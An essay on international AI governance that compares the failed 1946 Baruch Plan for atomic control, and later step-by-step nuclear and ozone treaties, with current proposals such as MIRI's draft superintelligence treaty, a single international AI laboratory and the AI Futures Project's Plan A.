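# A Baruch Plan for AI compared with step-by-step international agreements

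## The Baruch Plan of 1946 and why it failed

In June 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put the dangerous parts of atomic energy in every country under one international authority. The plan failed, and governments later developed nuclear arms control one treaty at a time. Advanced artificial intelligence now raises the same question of whether a single agreement can bring it under control or only a series of steps can.

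People who want a settlement worry most about superintelligence, meaning AI substantially more capable than humans at all cognitive tasks. Inspectors cannot measure intelligence the way they can weigh uranium, so proposals for control often use something countable, usually training compute, which is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model. A Baruch-style plan is a single comprehensive agreement that puts the dangerous part of a technology under international control everywhere. An incremental agreement is a limited deal on part of the problem, which its parties expect to extend later.

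### The proposals and the vote

Talk of international control began before anyone had used the bomb. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged President Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the American project and open negotiations. Bohr left thinking he had made a good impression, but according to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), he had mainly raised the suspicion that he might be a security risk. That September two senior science advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, warned that other countries could catch up with the United States within four years. In December 1945 Stalin agreed to a United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, and the General Assembly set it up the following month. Its twelve members were the eleven states then on the Security Council, plus Canada.

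Secretary of State James Byrnes asked a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to develop a US policy on international control of atomic energy. The committee passed the drafting to five consultants led by David Lilienthal of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power agency. Robert Oppenheimer, the leading physicist of the wartime bomb project, supplied the physics and the central idea. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* reached Byrnes on 17 March 1946.

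The consultants proposed to take dangerous atomic work out of national hands altogether. They thought an agreement that only outlawed atomic weapons was unrealistic, and they saw "no promise of adequate security" in adding inspectors to it. They reasoned that most of the steps toward a power station are also steps toward a bomb, so nations that ran their own mines and plants would be competing in dangerous work, and inspectors would have to police that competition from outside. Under their plan, an Atomic Development Authority would own or lease every useful deposit of uranium and thorium, build and run the plants that made nuclear fuel, and carry out all research on atomic explosives. Countries would keep the safer activities, such as most research and certain power reactors, under licence and with light inspection. The Authority would also keep reviewing which activities counted as dangerous,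 since the consultants expected this to change.

This design makes cheating easier to recognise. If only the Authority may own an enrichment plant, a national plant is itself a violation, whatever its owners intend (Williams 2005, *The Quick and the Dead*). The Authority would also spread its plants among countries, so that no state would end up with all of them if the system collapsed. The consultants relied on "denaturing" nuclear fuel so that nobody could use it in a bomb, which is not possible. They openly acknowledged that the plan would hasten the end of the American monopoly, because the United States would have to hand over its knowledge and some of its installations, but they believed the monopoly would end anyway.

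It is surprising that a government took this up, because even the new United Nations Charter imposed nothing so intrusive on national soil. Zaidi and Dafoe attribute the favourable reception to fear of the bomb, a terrible recent war, a general enthusiasm for building institutions and a vigorous campaign by atomic scientists.

On the day the report reached Byrnes, President Truman asked Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to represent the United States on the Commission. Truman chose him largely because Congress and conservatives would accept him, and soon regretted it. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for other people's report. He added guaranteed punishment for violators, which no Security Council veto could block, and asked for a survey of Soviet resources as a first step. He also left mining and refining to private industry, with the Authority owning or managing only what was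 potentially dangerous. Historians differ on how much he changed the plan. The US Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* treats enforcement as the only major change, while Zaidi and Dafoe think his changes together made the plan distinctly more hawkish and business-friendly. Baruch presented the plan on 14 June 1946.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, answered with a plan that reversed the order. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy their stocks within three months of the treaty taking effect, and systematic control would come afterwards. Violators would face punishment under their own country's laws, and the Security Council veto would stay. Only the United States had any bombs to destroy, so it could not accept this plan, and historians doubt that the Soviets expected it to.

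The negotiators then met 82 times in 28 weeks, by Time magazine's count. The technical work went best. Scientists from all twelve states met almost daily in August and found nothing in the available facts to suggest that effective control was technologically unfeasible. The Soviet member voted for that conclusion, with the reservation that the committee had limited information. The scientists expressly left aside whether control was *politically* feasible (UN Atomic Energy Commission, *Report to the Security Council*, 1946).

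According to the Department of Energy history, neither side showed any inclination to change its position on that question. In October a Soviet diplomat, A. A. Sobolev, privately told one of Baruch's aides that his government wanted to pursue its own policies without outside control. Zaidi and Dafoe judge that the Truman administration had given up on international control by the middle of 1946 and kept negotiating for propaganda purposes.

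Baruch forced a vote in the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 30 December 1946. Ten states voted in favour, none voted against, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Kihss (1946), in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*, reported it as a Commission vote in the *New York Herald Tribune*. The Australian Delegation, United Nations (1946), cabled the same thing home that evening, and Truman (1947), in *Letter Accepting Resignation of Bernard M. Baruch as U.S. Representative*, congratulated Baruch on acceptance "by the Commission". Zaidi and Dafoe place the vote in the Security Council, an easy mistake to make because nearly the same states sat on both bodies.

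The Commission decided by simple majority, so the two abstentions could not block anything there. The Soviet Union did have a veto in the Security Council, where the Commission's report went next. The ten states that voted yes had not bound themselves to anything. They had adopted an interim report that left the Authority's detailed powers, its financing and staffing, and the transition to full control for later study. A government could vote for it while giving up almost nothing, as Britain did before testing its own bomb in 1952.

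When the Council took up the report, Gromyko attacked the American proposals as one-sided. According to the UN Security Council's *Security Council Official Records* (1947), he argued on 14 February that they tended to secure a monopoly for one country and that the quarrel had already wasted eight months. The Council sent the problem back to the Commission in March. Wu (1972), in *The Baruch Plan*, follows the talks through two more reports, the last of which conceded a stalemate in May 1948. The negotiators gave up in November 1949. The Soviet Union had tested its first bomb that August, which surprised most American intelligence officers and military planners. The number of bombs grew from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 100 in 1949 and more than 10,000 by 1959.

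### Why it failed

Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the Baruch Plan failed for enough separate reasons that removing any one of them would probably not have saved it.

The plan failed partly because of problems that even well-meaning negotiators would have faced. International control had to come in stages, and any order of stages would favour one side. Any monitoring thorough enough to reassure the Americans would also have exposed the Soviet Union to dangers it would not accept. The two governments also disagreed about how strong each of them was, which made a fair exchange even harder to find.

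The American government was also half-hearted about the plan. Its army was demobilising fast, and many officials saw the bomb as the deterrent to a Soviet invasion of Western Europe. Others valued the diplomatic leverage it gave them. Most expected to keep their lead for years. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, thought the Soviet Union would need another one to two decades, partly because he believed it lacked good uranium. Baruch came to believe, in a line Williams quotes, that "America can get what it wants if she insists on it." Someone who expects a long monopoly has little reason to worry about an arms race and will tend to see giving up the monopoly as a loss. Bush and Conant's estimate had been much more accurate, since the Soviet test came just under five years after their memorandum.

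Historians think Stalin was unlikely to agree to any form of international control. From August 1945 he was fully committed to building a bomb, he did not seem to fear an arms race, and he opposed letting foreign inspectors into the country. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, and added that Stalin understood Truman would not give up his. If this is right, Stalin's position nearly explains the plan's failure by itself, since no American concession on the veto or the stages would have been enough. The evidence is limited, because historians have written much less about Soviet policy than about American policy, as Zaidi and Dafoe acknowledge, and a diplomat's recollection after four decades is weak support. Stalin's actions are better evidence. One historian estimates that his atomic programme cost more in absolute terms than the American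 one, although the Soviet Union was far poorer.

Growing mistrust made these problems worse. The two governments quarrelled over Poland, Romania and Germany, and then over Iran. Truman cancelled wartime aid to the Soviet Union. The discovery of Soviet atomic espionage further reduced trust, although historians disagree about how much it changed American policy. Churchill gave his "Iron Curtain" speech in the same month that Acheson's committee finished its work.

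Several people have thought the Americans handled the matter badly. Oppenheimer called Soviet non-cooperation an essential part of the explanation, but not all of it. Summerscales (2026) relates in *The Race to Nonproliferation* that Oppenheimer also blamed his own government for going through the United Nations instead of dealing with Moscow at the highest level. Wu faults American policymakers for relying too much on a technical plan and paying too little attention to what the Soviet Union required. Zaidi and Dafoe also describe much confusion, as well as Baruch's vanity, but they doubt that a clearer and better-informed process would have produced an agreement. They add that any agreement might soon have broken down.

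What it would have taken, they think, is a substantially different world. They offer five "distant counterfactuals":

- The Soviet Union might have settled for junior status beside the United States. One historian speculates that Stalin's death in the autumn of 1945 could have brought in more accommodating successors.
- The two powers might have had fewer conflicting interests in Europe and Asia.
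- They might have been equal in both conventional and nuclear strength, which would have made a symmetrical bargain easier to find.
- Their leaders might have looked much further ahead, or feared an arms race far more.
- The United States might have stopped the Soviet programme by force.

The last of these had advocates. In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot proposed an ultimatum under which Moscow would accept the Baruch Plan or see American atomic bombs fall on its atomic facilities. It was doubtful that the United States could carry out the threat, since it had only 13 bombs at the end of 1947 and little idea where to aim them. The ultimatum would also have imposed control by conquest, leaving hardly any of the agreement. For AI, the counterfactual most worth remembering is equality of strength. Much of the trouble in 1946 arose because only one side had the weapon, and equally matched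 rivals would at least avoid that problem.

Some people in the AI debate take a more optimistic view of 1946. They think that the plan failed but was not hopeless, and that a deal on AI need not be harder than a nuclear deal seemed in the late 1940s. Some evidence supports this view. The scientists agreed that control was technically possible. On the day of the vote, Gromyko accepted that the control and inspection bodies could make everyday decisions by majority. Kihss described the veto over punishments as the only major point of divergence.

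That description makes the negotiations sound more promising than they were, however. At the final meeting, Gromyko also repeated his opening demand from June for an early ban on atomic weapons, and the United States still would not disarm before controls were in place. The evidence is stronger that the plan would have failed for any of several reasons, at least with those two governments in that year. Even on the hopeful reading, Washington and Moscow took more than two decades to agree to limit their arsenals, and there may not be that much time to reach an agreement on AI.

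### How far the comparison with AI goes

The nuclear case is appealing as a comparison for AI because influential people in the only state with the technology seriously considered giving up its monopoly to prevent an arms race, which has seldom happened. The science was also moving fast, and many people believed it could end civilisation. But Zaidi and Dafoe list many ways in which AI differs, most of which make control harder.

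States funded and controlled atomic technology in its early decades, whereas private companies do most of the work on AI and will probably advance the science whatever governments do. Atomic work took place at a few guarded sites and its economic value was uncertain, so an authority that took over the world's uranium in 1946 would have disrupted relatively little of the world's business. AI is already a major economic technology used around the world, its methods are much more widely known, and the barriers to entry are lower.

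The dangers of AI are also harder to see than those of nuclear weapons. Everyone knew what had happened to Hiroshima, while the accident risks of AI can seem subtle, dependent on theory or fantastic. They may be harder to manage too, because AI is a complex system that adapts, unlike a bomb or a power plant. Verification, or checking that the other parties are keeping an agreement, also looks harder for AI. One country can detect another's nuclear tests and missile deployments without its help, and governments can control the nuclear supply chain without disrupting much industry.

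Once a country has nuclear forces that could survive an attack and strike back, more warheads add little to its security. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious plateau like this in the strategic value of AI. This difference may be the one that matters most for bargaining, because a government is freer to discuss limits once it has enough of something, and nobody knows how much AI would be enough.

A few of the differences, however, make agreement easier today. The United States and the Soviet Union had incompatible economic systems and knew little about each other, while today's great powers have more in common, know more about each other and have a less zero-sum relationship. That judgement dates from 2021, and of all the differences listed, this is the one politics can most quickly undo. The end of the war is harder to classify, because it made radical proposals respectable, an advantage AI lacks,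 but also left the victors quarrelling over half of Europe.

Zaidi and Dafoe caution that this is a single case. One large shock could have changed the result, so it is poor evidence of how such attempts usually turn out. This is compatible with their claim that the failure was overdetermined, because that claim takes the conditions of the time as given. The plan had very little chance with Stalin in power, the American monopoly and the quarrel over Europe, but those conditions would have been different if Stalin had died in 1945. Zaidi and Dafoe therefore advise readers to put less weight on the fact that the plan failed and more on how the people involved formed their beliefs, responded to new information and made their choices.

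## What makes an AI proposal resemble the Baruch Plan

Several well-known people in AI have spoken favourably of a Baruch Plan for AI. Rufo Guerreschi, an activist who campaigns for one, lists the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute. They may not all want the same thing, because the 1946 plan had several parts and a person can like some of them without the rest. Five features set it apart from an ordinary arms treaty:

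- It was one comprehensive instrument. A single treaty would have covered mines, plants, research and weapons.
- An international body would have owned or directly run the dangerous work. Inspectors who visit national programmes do much less than this, because they leave the work in national hands.
- It would have constrained states that stayed outside. An Authority that held the world's useful uranium and thorium would have left an outsider little to build with, unless the outsider had ore of its own.
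- No great power could have vetoed the punishment of a violator.
- The state with the lead would have given it up.

A proposal with all five features is a full Baruch-style plan, and one with fewer resembles it only partly. A proposal can have some of the features without the others, as happened in 1946. Baruch added the rule against vetoes to a report that had no such rule, and he reduced the international ownership that the consultants had made central to it.

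Four kinds of AI proposal show how these features combine. Guerreschi founded the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI, which launched in December 2024 and wants a bold global treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the text of a possible treaty under which the United States and China would lead a worldwide halt. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group that expects superintelligence to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with present methods, published it in November 2025. The AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, published in July 2026, is a year-by-year scenario in which many companies advance slowly and in public view. In 2023, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed giving one international laboratory a monopoly on advanced AI.

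| Feature of the 1946 plan | Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI | Joint laboratory (2023) | MIRI draft (2025) | Plan A (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One comprehensive instrument | Yes, as an aim | Yes | Yes, as drafted | Mostly: one US-China deal that widens |
| International ownership or direct control | Not specified | Yes | Partly: owners keep their chips but need joint approval for medium-sized training runs | No: companies own and run the data centres, and both governments audit them |
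| Reach over states that do not join | Not specified | Yes, as an aim | Yes | Partly, through the supply of chips |
| Punishment that no great power can veto | Not specified | Left open | Not jointly, but any member may act alone | No joint penalty, only a mutual threat |
| The leader gives up its lead | Unclear: promises to secure US economic leadership | Yes, to the laboratory | Yes | Yes |

### The namesake

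The Coalition began with a plan for how to write a treaty. *Introducing the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI* (Guerreschi, 2025) called for a new global federal organisation to manage the extreme risks of AI and share its benefits. Guerreschi thought ordinary treaty negotiations were bound to fail, as he believes they have on climate change and, since 1946, on nuclear weapons. He preferred a constituent assembly like the American convention of 1787, which would meet to draft a founding document by a deadline. Powerful states would have more say in the drafting and a larger share of the benefits, which he attributed to "geopolitical realism".

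He also argued against leaving the drafting to the United States and China, because nobody outside could judge how the talks were going until the two governments published a finished treaty. He added that other countries would refuse to obey very strict bans if they had not participated fully in writing them.

The Coalition has since turned to those two governments anyway. In an appeal for funds written before the meetings then planned for 2026 between Presidents Trump and Xi, Guerreschi describes a campaign to reach about a dozen people who might persuade Trump to lead a treaty jointly with Xi. They include JD Vance, Sam Altman and Steve Bannon. He argues that a perfect treaty among a hundred other countries would achieve nothing without the United States and China, and that neither leader is likely to join a treaty led by someone else. Oppenheimer had wanted a similarly direct approach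 to Moscow. But Guerreschi's earlier objection, that countries with no part in the drafting may not comply, still applies, and he does not return to it in the appeal.

He is much clearer about who should make the deal than about its terms. He requires the treaty to reliably prevent superintelligence and grave misuse, and to reduce the concentration of power and wealth. Neither text explains what the new organisation would own, how it would treat outsiders or whether a great power could block a penalty. He refers readers to a strategic memo of more than 350 pages. He says it profiles the people around Trump and argues that such a treaty would probably prevent both superintelligence and global authoritarianism.

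He promises Trump that the treaty would "secure and future-proof US economic leadership" and prevent Chinese dominance. This is an odd fit with the Baruch Plan, because the consultants of 1946 told their own government that their plan would hasten the end of the American atomic monopoly. A country could perhaps stay ahead economically while giving up the race to superintelligence, so the promise does not rule out a Baruch-style treaty. It may also be a sensible promise to make to an American president, but it gives Xi less reason to sign.

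### One laboratory for the world

The 2023 plan by Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis is the closest match to the Atomic Development Authority. It proposes a laboratory called the Multinational AGI Consortium, after artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI at human level across all kinds of thinking. The consortium would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Its member states would run it together, share the benefits and stop all other advanced AI development, while work on narrower systems could continue elsewhere. As in the 1946 plan, the dangerous work would go on, but in one jointly owned place. Scher and colleagues classify the plan's purpose as avoiding a race, since a sole developer has no competitors. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis set aside whether such a ban was politically possible and what rules would enforce it, so their plan shares the Baruch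 Plan's central feature but has very few of its provisions for enforcing it.

Later versions of the idea mostly go by the name "CERN for AI", after the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, and tend to weaken or drop the worldwide monopoly. Miles Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, describes a small coalition of companies and countries that grows steadily, which he offers as one reasonably well-specified scenario to start a discussion. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) borrows from the nuclear institutions that came after the Baruch Plan. An international agency would certify each country's AI regulation, countries without a certified system could not import advanced chips, and the largest training runs could go to a joint project of the United States and its allies. The joint project would pool the allies' work but keep the lead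 within their bloc, which is nearly the reverse of what the American consultants offered in 1946.

In Europe, the meaning of "CERN for AI" has shifted further. *Building CERN for AI*, by the think tank CFG, is a blueprint for a well-funded research laboratory that would work on trustworthy AI and help Europe overcome its weakness in technology. CFG presents it as an answer to a call from Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. Such a laboratory could exist alongside any number of American and Chinese companies.

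The stronger version still has some supporters. The day after publishing Plan A, the AI Futures Project listed a "CERN for AI" among the plans that might compete with it. It defined this as an international project for frontier AI, with regulators holding every other project substantially behind. It also noted that nobody had publicly worked out any of these rival plans in nearly as much depth as Plan A. So the design most like the Baruch Plan is also one of the least developed, and the two most detailed plans both omit its central feature.

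### Control without ownership

MIRI's draft has fifteen articles. An Executive Council sets policy by consensus and starts with two members, the United States and China. MIRI's *Summary* describes these two as the members "initially and perhaps ultimately". A Coalition Technical Body under the council tracks chips, reviews training plans and keeps a list of approved techniques. In an emergency its director can change a threshold at once, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it.

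The main limits are on training compute. Members would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from both American and Chinese on-site inspectors, and smaller runs would need no permission. For further training of existing models, the ban would start at 10^23 FLOP. Scher and colleagues count 50 to 100 models already trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Developers have released many of these openly, so nobody can take them back, but states can limit how much people improve them.

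These limits are strict enough to rule out training runs that companies have already done. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is above the proposed ban at 10^24. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training the model, so they set the compute limit low to leave a margin for error.

The draft also covers chips and research. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in a declared and monitored facility. At full speed, 16 H100s need about a week to perform 10^22 operations and about two years to perform 10^24, so a cluster small enough to escape the rule would be poorly suited to breaking the main ban.

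Better algorithms could invalidate these calculations by reducing the compute that training requires. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that pace, a model that needs 10^24 FLOP now would need only 10^22 in a little over four years. By the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. The draft would therefore restrict research that makes general AI more capable or much cheaper to train, as well as research on more efficient AI chips and ways to spread training over many sites. Work on narrow applications such as medical diagnosis could continue.

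Companies and governments would keep their chips and existing models under the draft, and no international body would own anything important. The draft would still achieve much of what international ownership was meant to achieve in 1946. A large undeclared cluster would be a violation whatever its purpose, as a national enrichment plant would have been under the Baruch Plan. Members would treat any unauthorised development above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, so they would not have to argue about intentions. The power to approve and pause training runs also goes beyond ordinary inspection.

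The remaining difference is that the Atomic Development Authority would have done the dangerous work itself, whereas under MIRI's draft nobody does it. Scher and colleagues believe that no one knows how to align advanced AI with human values, "including regulators or an international standards body". If they are right, moving the work to an international laboratory would not make it safe. They mention a globally monitored development project only as one possible condition for lifting the halt. They leave so much to national governments because they expect the United States and China to insist on checking each other themselves, and because they want each country to give up as little autonomy as possible. They keep the council small because two governments can change the rules faster than many.

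Plan A is less like the Baruch Plan on this point. *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) calls it a recommendation and "*not* a prediction". In the scenario, the United States and China reach a deal in 2029, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the two governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, find nearly all the existing ones and put them in data centres that both can audit. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek still do the training, under a common ceiling on capabilities that both countries raise at the same time. In the mid-2030s, the companies stop for some years at about the level of the most brilliant humans.

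The proposal would also make almost all AI research public, including code, algorithms and experimental results. The main exception is a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, which would stay locked inside the data centres. Anyone could buy computing time there and study the newest models on the same terms as a company's own researchers. The *AI 2040 transparency plan* argues that officials who regulate AI today depend on experts employed by the companies they regulate, and that public research would let outsiders check the safety arguments. Companies would also have less reason to race for a better algorithm if their competitors could read it immediately.

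The reason most relevant to ownership is the fear of concentrated power. The project thinks that whoever controls the best AIs may control much else, so it wants many companies in many countries to have similarly powerful AIs. A single world laboratory would put them all in one place. The consultants of 1946 had a milder version of this worry and addressed it by spreading the Authority's plants among countries. That protects against one state seizing the plants, but it does little to limit the power of the people who run the Authority.

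The consultants objected to inspecting national programmes because peaceful and dangerous work overlap. The same is true of AI, since the chips that run a chatbot can also train a new model. This objection has some force against MIRI's draft, but its inspectors would at least be looking for something that no member may do at all. It is more serious for Plan A, where rival companies would carry on with the dangerous research and auditors would have to judge whether each new step was still acceptable. International ownership, on the other hand, would now mean taking over a large part of a major industry.

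### Outsiders, the veto and the lead

MIRI's draft is stricter with outsiders than the Baruch Plan was. Only members could own AI chips that, if unsupervised, might contribute to superintelligence. A departing state would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its larger clusters, and other members could still act against it afterwards. Scher and colleagues have in mind the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970, which probably kept the number of nuclear states down. But India, Pakistan and Israel never joined it and built bombs, and North Korea joined and then left. Scher and colleagues think a single superintelligence anywhere would be a disaster for everyone, whereas a few exceptions may be tolerable with nuclear weapons.

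Taiwan is an awkward case because it makes most of the world's AI chips and its status is disputed. The draft copies existing nuclear practice to solve this. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty but considers itself bound by its principles, and it admits inspectors under a three-way arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

Plan A relies more on controlling supply. Other countries become what *Introducing Plan A* calls "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers", who follow the rules in return for data centres, access to the AIs and a share of the wealth. Alexander regards even this as a "nice gesture", because no other country could do much with AI alone. The few companies that design and make advanced chips are in the United States, China or places that depend on those two countries, and they would sell only to licensed customers. Restricting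 chip sales is the modern counterpart of buying up the world's uranium, and it may work better, because a country can find ore in its own ground, while a leading chip factory needs machines that, as MIRI points out, only the Dutch company ASML makes.

Neither plan follows Baruch on the veto. Every member of MIRI's council can block a decision, so the council could not condemn the United States or China without that country's consent. This gives the two leading powers roughly what Gromyko demanded for the Soviet Union. To compensate, the draft lets any member act alone, as a last resort, against a project to build superintelligence, and the council reviews the action afterwards. Scher and colleagues argue that states will defend themselves in any case, and that it is better to write down the conditions. Plan A relies on a mutual threat to destroy computing hardware if the deal collapses. In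 both AI plans, violators would mainly face the other great power rather than the whole membership, as Baruch wanted.

Both plans ask the United States to give up its lead. Scher and colleagues list this among the costs of their agreement, though the United States would give up less than under the Baruch Plan. Members would get access to models they had not trained only if the owner allowed it, whereas in 1946 the United States would have handed over knowledge and installations. The AI lead is also far shorter than the one General Groves believed he had. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months.

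The leading companies would give up more under Plan A, since they would have to publish the methods that keep them ahead. The project's very rough guess is that about 67 percent of algorithmic progress would leak to secret projects under full openness, compared with 14 percent if researchers worked in isolation at secure sites. The project accepts this leakage because it considers bad regulation a greater danger than secret projects. The *AI 2040 transparency plan* concedes that leading AI companies and large parts of the US executive branch will probably dislike the idea.

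The paper predicts that China would be easier to persuade because it is behind and would benefit from enforced parity. The events of 1946 are a reason to doubt this. The Soviet Union was also behind, so a plan to end the American nuclear monopoly should have appealed to it, but Stalin preferred to build his own bomb.

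## What an incremental agreement is, and how nuclear arms control was built by steps

After the Baruch Plan failed, governments signed a long series of smaller agreements on nuclear weapons, each covering part of the problem and leaving the rest for later. People who expect AI agreements to come the same way often point to this history. But "step by step" can mean at least four different things:

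- Obligations can start weak and become binding. Governments first agree on principles or set up a forum for talks, and they add firm limits later.
- Membership can start small and grow, as the European Community did from its original six states.
- The subject can widen. Governments might restrict the testing of a weapon first, then its spread, then the number each side may own.
- A single treaty can set out all its stages in advance, with a timetable or a list of conditions for moving from one to the next.

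New organisations often start with weak obligations and adopt binding ones later. *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation* (Downs, 1998) gives the examples of two Asian bodies, ASEAN and APEC, whose early agreements were often little more than statements of principle or arrangements to negotiate. Members had little to gain by breaking such agreements, so they could reach them easily while trust was low.

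A staged treaty is hard to classify because it is both comprehensive and gradual. The Baruch Plan was itself staged, since the Americans meant international control to arrive in phases. The best test is whether each government must consent again before a new stage binds it. A treaty is a Baruch-style plan carried out over time if governments accept the whole sequence at the start, including the end state, and later stages bind them without a new decision by each government. When each stage does need new consent, the agreement is incremental, however ambitious its stated aims, so a timetable that any great power can veto at every stage is a series of separate deals.

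The form of consent determines when the hardest bargaining takes place. A staged comprehensive treaty requires a government to accept the final outcome before seeing whether the early stages work. Under an incremental agreement, a government can stop after any step and keep what it has gained. This makes the first step easier to accept, but no one can be sure that governments will reach the last one.

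### The nuclear treaties

The first step was the International Atomic Energy Agency, which President Eisenhower proposed in 1953 and which began work in 1957. It lacked most of the powers that the United States had proposed for an international atomic body in 1946. The agency promoted civilian nuclear power and could check that states were not diverting material to weapons, but only where they had agreed to inspection. It did not take over mines or enrichment plants, and the states with bombs gave up nothing. But it established a permanent inspectorate that later treaties could use.

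In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They had talked for years about banning all tests but could not agree on inspections inside their own countries. Leaving out underground tests let them avoid the problem, because they could detect the other kinds from a distance. The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout. It did much less to slow weapons development, since the three governments moved their tests underground, and most nuclear tests in history took place after 1963.

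The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970, extended control to many more countries on unequal terms. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept the Agency's inspections of their civilian nuclear work. In return, the treaty promised them access to civilian nuclear technology, and the nuclear powers agreed to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The treaty is still incremental, because although it names disarmament as a goal, any actual reduction would need another agreement.

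The United States and the Soviet Union first limited their own arsenals in 1972, 26 years after Baruch presented his plan. The agreements, known as SALT I, restricted missile defences and froze the number of launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles. In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) define a treaty's depth as how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it, and they find the launcher freeze shallow. The United States was not building new land-based launchers at the time, and the Soviet Union was allowed to finish the ones it had started. Both could add missiles on submarines, and the agreement did little to stop them from improving the weapons they had.

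The two governments signed SALT II in 1979 but never ratified it. It would have cut the number of launchers and bombers, but let the number of land-based missiles with several warheads rise by 40 percent by 1985. Downs and colleagues calculate that total nuclear weapons, including the cruise missiles it allowed on each bomber, could have grown by 50 to 70 percent.

Large cuts came only with START I, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in July 1991. It reduced the missiles and bombers it covered by about 30 percent and their warheads by 40 percent, and it let each side inspect the other's bases. Downs and colleagues still hesitate to call the agreement deep, because the Soviet Union was near its end and comparing the cuts with its earlier behaviour may exaggerate what the treaty achieved. They point out that nobody would measure NATO's success by comparing Germany's behaviour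 during the Second World War with its behaviour afterwards.

The arsenals grew enormously while governments were taking these steps. In 1959 the United States had over 10,000 bombs, and governments had taken only one of the five steps, creating the International Atomic Energy Agency. The American stockpile peaked at about 31,000 in the late 1960s and was already shrinking by the time of SALT I, so no treaty limit can explain the start of its decline. The Soviet stockpile kept growing, and the world total reached roughly 70,000 in the mid-1980s.

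Downs and colleagues list more than a dozen American arms control agreements between 1959 and 1972, including treaties on Antarctica, outer space and the seabed, and a direct communications line between Washington and Moscow. Many of these were useful, but the number of treaties is a poor measure of how fast the main danger is growing.

A better argument for the early steps is that they made later ones possible. The Non-Proliferation Treaty gave the Agency's inspectors a much larger job than they had in 1957. In *Cold War to Code War* (2024), the campaign group ControlAI credits SALT with introducing ways to check compliance from outside a country, building some trust and preparing the way for real reductions. The group suggests that AI agreements could begin similarly, with shared technical standards or outside audits, and that governments could then deepen their commitments.

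This is plausible. START I drew on two decades of experience with counting and monitoring missiles. But it also came when Soviet leaders badly wanted to end the Cold War, and there is no way to know which mattered more. The wait for large cuts was also dangerous. ControlAI itself lists close calls in 1962 and 1983, both before those cuts.

### The ozone treaties

Governments moved much faster to protect the ozone layer. The Vienna Convention of 1985 committed its members to research and cooperation but did not limit chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the chemicals in refrigerators and spray cans that were damaging the ozone layer. In *On Compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) call this kind of treaty an umbrella agreement, one that builds consensus in preparation for more specific rules. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 set those rules, requiring industrial countries to halve their CFC consumption by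 the end of the 1990s.

The protocol took effect in 1989 with only 29 states and the European Community as members. Together they accounted for 82 percent of the world's CFC consumption (Gilligan 2004, *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*). In 1990, five years after the original convention, which had set no limits, the members agreed to eliminate CFCs by 2000. In 1992 they moved the date up to 1996 for industrial countries. They later added other chemicals, and by 2009 every member of the United Nations had joined.

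Several conditions helped. In 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, which made the danger easy to picture. A few companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the biggest, DuPont, could expect to sell the substitutes. Members restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out. Poorer countries had ten extra years to comply and, from 1990, a fund to help them pay.

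The Montreal Protocol also made its controls unusually easy to tighten. Once members had accepted controls on a chemical, a qualified majority could make the cuts steeper for all of them without a new round of ratification. Adding a new chemical still required an amendment that each government had to ratify for itself. The protocol was therefore partly a staged treaty and partly an incremental one, which may be part of why it worked so well.

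AI lacks some of these advantages. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (2025), by Aaron Scher, the lead author of MIRI's draft treaty, puts the market for CFCs at around $10 billion at the time of the protocol and the stock market value of the chip company Nvidia alone at $4 trillion. This is a loose comparison because it sets sales against share value, but Nvidia's sales in the year to January 2025 were about $130 billion, still thirteen times the size of the CFC market. Makers of advanced AI also have no substitute to sell instead.

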